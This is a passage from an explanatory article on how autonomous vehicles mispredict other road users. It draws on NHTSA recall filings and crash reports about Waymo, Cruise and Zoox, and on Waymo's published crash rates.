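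The combined planner of Distelzweig and colleagues switches in the opposite direction. PDM-Closed drives by default, and the self-play network takes over only when all 15 of PDM-Closed's plans would lead to a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The system therefore doesn't need to recognise unfamiliar situations, and it did better than either part alone in nearly every kind of traffic. But PDM-Closed scores its plans as if other road users will hold their speed. If the car ahead is about to brake, an unsafe plan can score as safe, and the system won't switch to the network.

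Most of these detectors would fail on the inattentive driver in the merge. If the network predicts that the driver will yield, the predicted path stays on the road and breaks no rule, so the classifier would be unlikely to reject it. Copies of the network trained on the same recordings would probably make the same prediction, and the driver's past motion looks normal. Switching to the planning-based model would not help, because it assumes that the driver has seen the ego vehicle.

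## Crashes and recalls caused by wrong predictions

Wrong predictions have occasionally caused crashes on the road. When a company in the United States finds a safety defect in its automated driving software, it notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in a Part 573 report. This counts as a recall, although the vehicles usually just receive new software. Operators must also report individual crashes, including minor ones. The descriptions below come from these reports, which the companies write themselves.

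Between 2022 and 2025, four such recalls followed collisions in which the ego vehicle wrongly predicted how another vehicle would move. A fifth collision, in 2016, did not lead to a recall but closely resembles the merge.

### Drivers who broke with custom

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, pulled towards the kerb of a wide lane to prepare for a right turn, but sandbags blocked its way. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), written when Waymo was still Google's self-driving project, the car stopped, let some vehicles pass and began to move back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph. It had detected a bus approaching from behind at 15 mph and predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead. The bus kept going, and the car hit its side. No one was injured, according to CBS News, which cited the accident report Google filed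 with California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

The test driver had watched the bus in the mirror and also thought it would slow down, so a predictor that matched an experienced person's judgement would have made the same mistake. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This correction is sensible because, if most drivers are in cars and most of them yield, a predictor that ignores the type of vehicle can be right about most vehicles and still be wrong about most buses.

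The bus driver broke no obvious rule, but the other driver in a 2022 collision broke two. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes one of the company's driverless cars making an unprotected left turn, a turn across oncoming traffic with no signal to hold that traffic back. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The ego vehicle predicted that this car would turn right, into the road the ego vehicle was entering, and braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. But the other driver left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the ego vehicle, which had stopped in the other car's path.

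The car's lane suggested a turn, but its speed was evidence against one. Suppose the corner had a radius of 10 metres and the driver would accept a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². The car would have had to slow to about 6 m/s (14 mph) before turning. Slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes at least 23 metres when braking at 6 m/s². If the car was still going 40 mph less than 23 metres from the corner, it could hardly have made the turn. The filing doesn't give the car's distance from the corner, so this calculation can't show how reasonable the prediction was.

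This driver's behavior would have violated the assumptions of an assume-guarantee contract under which drivers in a turning lane must turn, and of an RSS bound under which drivers keep to the speed limit. The braking command came from a safety feature that Cruise calls the reflexive planner. In this case it also relied on the prediction, so it could not protect the vehicle when the prediction was wrong.

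Police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise nevertheless suspended unprotected left turns and reduced the area where its cars drove until it released new software on 6 July, 33 days after the crash. It reported that the new version predicts better in similar conditions and would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise recalled 80 vehicles because NHTSA suggested a recall as the right way to inform the public.

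Cruise counted one such event in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. Cruise would have needed about 370,000 turns without a repeat to show with 95 percent confidence that the new software's rate was below one in 123,560.

### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

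On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible link. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of it, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. When the bus then slowed down, the car's software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

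The rear section of the bus was in full view and slowing, but the prediction depended on a section that the car could no longer see. Tracking hidden objects is usually useful, because a car hidden behind a truck is still on the road. The mistake was to give an estimate of the hidden section more weight than a measurement of the visible one. Cruise had introduced the faulty feature on 12 January and replaced the software in all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash. It reported no other collision from the same cause.

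Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with a towed pickup that had no driver. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a central turn lane, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane wrongly predicted the pickup's motion, and the car's front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries. Waymo (2024) reported that neither car had a passenger.

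Waymo attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. It did not give the path its cars had predicted, but almost every vehicle on the road moves in line with its body, and a predictor may rely on that pattern. For example, if a towed pickup is travelling at 10 m/s with its body turned 15 degrees from its direction of travel, such a predictor will place it 2.6 metres too far to one side after one second. That could be enough to make an occupied lane appear about to clear.

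The second collision also shows a risk of fleets that share software. All 444 vehicles in Waymo's recall had the same weakness, so the second car was likely to repeat the first car's mistake, whereas a second human driver might well have judged the odd-looking load correctly. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January.

### A confident prediction about a creeping car

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car edging out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane, and plan its path accordingly. If the car stops instead, the robotaxi may not be able to respond in time. Zoox found that this happened only above 40 mph.

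Zoox does not describe the planned path, but too much confidence in the prediction could cause a crash here. A robotaxi that is almost certain the car will cross its lane may steer to pass behind the car. If the car then stops halfway out, it blocks that path. A planner that gave substantial weight to both outcomes would have reason to slow down early, while either path was still possible. The fault is probably limited to higher speeds because of braking distance. At 6 m/s², a vehicle needs 27 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 15 metres from 30 mph, so a late correction is more likely to succeed at the lower speed.

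One crash cannot show that a predictor is badly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated one is sometimes wrong. Zoox had more evidence than the crash, since it also reproduced the condition in simulation. Its filing is unusually specific in mentioning confidence. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), the regulator's summary of the same recall, mentions an inaccurate prediction but not the confidence or the speed.

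Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later it resumed them in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. It identified the root cause the next day, then tested new software in simulation and on cars with safety drivers. By 17 April it had installed the software on all vehicles in use on public roads. The recall covered 270 vehicles. Zoox did not explain how the software had changed.

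### Braking for collisions that were not coming

Overly pessimistic predictions can also be dangerous. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers all 1,194 cars in its US fleet, which could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind. Cruise listed three possible triggers: a wrong prediction of the follower's path, poorer sensor measurements at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. NHTSA had opened an investigation after three rear-end collisions, all with a safety driver on board. Cruise argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but filed the recall at NHTSA's request. By then it had updated perception, prediction and planning, so the improvement can't be credited to prediction alone.

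Zoox had a similar problem with motorcycles. In San Francisco on 28 April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. In a chronology for a recall in March 2025, Zoox wrote that the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle hit the car from behind. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another test car had braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle trying to overtake ran into it. Zoox updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November.

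Zoox's preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the collisions minor. NHTSA examined the hard braking events and found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries.

Simulations usually count a cautious planner's needless braking as lost time, but on a real road someone may be following too closely to stop.

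### Why the filings cannot rank rules and networks

The filings seldom show whether the faulty predictor was an explicit model, a neural network or a mixture. Cruise and Waymo entered "NR", for not reported, in the field for the cause of the defect in their filings about the left turn, the articulated bus and the towed pickup. Zoox filled in the field for its Las Vegas crash, but mostly repeated its description of the defect.

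The errors alone do not show whether the cars used explicit or learned models. A network could receive the two linked sections of a bus as separate inputs, so representing a bus that way does not require an explicit model. The assumption that vehicles move along the line of their bodies could be a rule written by an engineer or a pattern that a network learned because nearly all recorded vehicles follow it. Waymo's researchers published MotionLM, a learned model, in the year of the towed-pickup collisions, but the cars may not have been using it.

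Even if every company named its method, the filings would not show which kind of predictor fails less often. Comparing failure rates requires knowing how many comparable situations each kind was used in, and of these filings, only Cruise's on left turns gives such a number. Recalls also leave out wrong predictions that caused only a delay or a near miss.

The speed of the repairs limits what anyone can know about them.

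| Collision | Vehicles recalled | Days until the first fix | Days until every vehicle had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | 33 | 33 |
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 9 | 32 |
| Zoox, creeping car | 270 | 8 | 9 |

A quick fix leaves less time for a known fault to cause another crash. But two days, or even a month, is too short to observe how often a rare error recurs on the road, so the companies had to rely mainly on simulation and limited testing. Such tests can show that the new software handles the original situation and close variations of it, but they provide less evidence about how it will handle other unusual vehicles.

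### Recalls for other reasons

Most of Waymo's and Zoox's 2026 recalls had little to do with predicting drivers. In May, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In June, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reported that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists 3,871 affected vehicles. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis, after one drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire.

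Two recalls from December 2025 were also mainly about problems other than wrong predictions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* attributes unnecessary lane crossings to several causes, including the software mislabelling double-parked vehicles.

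Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One followed 11 incidents in which cars entered closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

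The other November recall is closer to a prediction failure. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filings, describes a collision in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo car recognised the officer's signal and stopped, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the road ahead cleared, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain a command once it lost sight of the person who had given it.

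Waymo's software gave too little weight to an instruction from someone hidden from view. This is almost the reverse of the articulated bus collision, in which Cruise's software relied too much on an estimate of something hidden. If Waymo's software had retained the command, it could also have predicted that the crossing traffic still had permission to go. Waymo had completed the update by 6 November and knew of no other collision with this cause.

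Later events show that a company's own tests can pass software that still fails on the road, which is some reason to be careful with claims that a fault will not recur. Waymo restricted its cars on 6 November to keep them out of closed freeway lanes, but three more entered such lanes on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is also investigating whether the school bus update failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. These were failures to recognise or obey a rule, and nothing similar is on record for the prediction fixes described above.

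### Who starts the serious crashes

Recalls cover only the crashes that a company or NHTSA traced to a defect. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed a wider sample of 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
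|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo, but vehicles near it crashed | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear responsibility | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so no prediction would have helped much. Better predictions might have helped in some of the 12 crashes with a moving Waymo. In three of these, a driver turned left across its path, and in four, a driver crossed over from the opposite direction. The reports don't show whether there was time to react.

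The review found that when a Waymo contributed to a crash, it had usually been too cautious. One car entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely, but the next one collided with a pickup, which fell onto another road below. In a couple of rear-end crashes, the Waymo may have braked unnecessarily. The strongest candidate for an exception was a crash in Santa Monica, where a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph before it hit a child near a school. It is unclear whether the car should have been going more slowly.

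The review depends on Waymo's own crash reports, and whoever caused a collision may not have been the only one who could have prevented it. Even so, in 72 of the 78 crashes someone else ran into the Waymo, so wrong predictions by the Waymo can explain only a small part of the total unless many of those collisions followed needless braking.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars and compares them with estimates for human drivers on similar streets. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives crashes per million miles.

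| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or equivalent human-driven vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Because 3 is such a small count, the long-run average for that distance could be nearly 9. That would still be about 85 percent below the human figure, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to luck.

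The breakdown by crash type is more relevant to prediction. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It had 12 between vehicles moving side by side or changing lanes, compared with 68 expected. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, from an expected 169 to 88. This fits the review's finding that human drivers often hit Waymos from behind.

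An ego vehicle most needs to predict other drivers at intersections and during lane changes, so the low crash numbers there suggest that Waymo's predictions are usually good enough for its planner. But these numbers don't measure the predictions separately. A car that never speeds or runs a red light, and has no drunk driver, would avoid many intersection crashes even with mediocre predictions, and it can wait when it is uncertain what others will do.

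The comparison is imperfect. The human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this only in the row for any reported injury, so human drivers may do worse than the other rows show. The company also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human figures exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. For both Waymo and human drivers, the counts include only crashes in which something touched the vehicle being counted, so Waymo's count would leave out the pickup that fell from the freeway. Other American robotaxi companies have much smaller fleets and publish less, so their rates are harder to judge.

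Waymo's total, about 9 million hours at 30 miles per hour, also combines many versions of the software, including those that Waymo later recalled, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the current version mispredicts a driver or how often such an error would lead to a crash.
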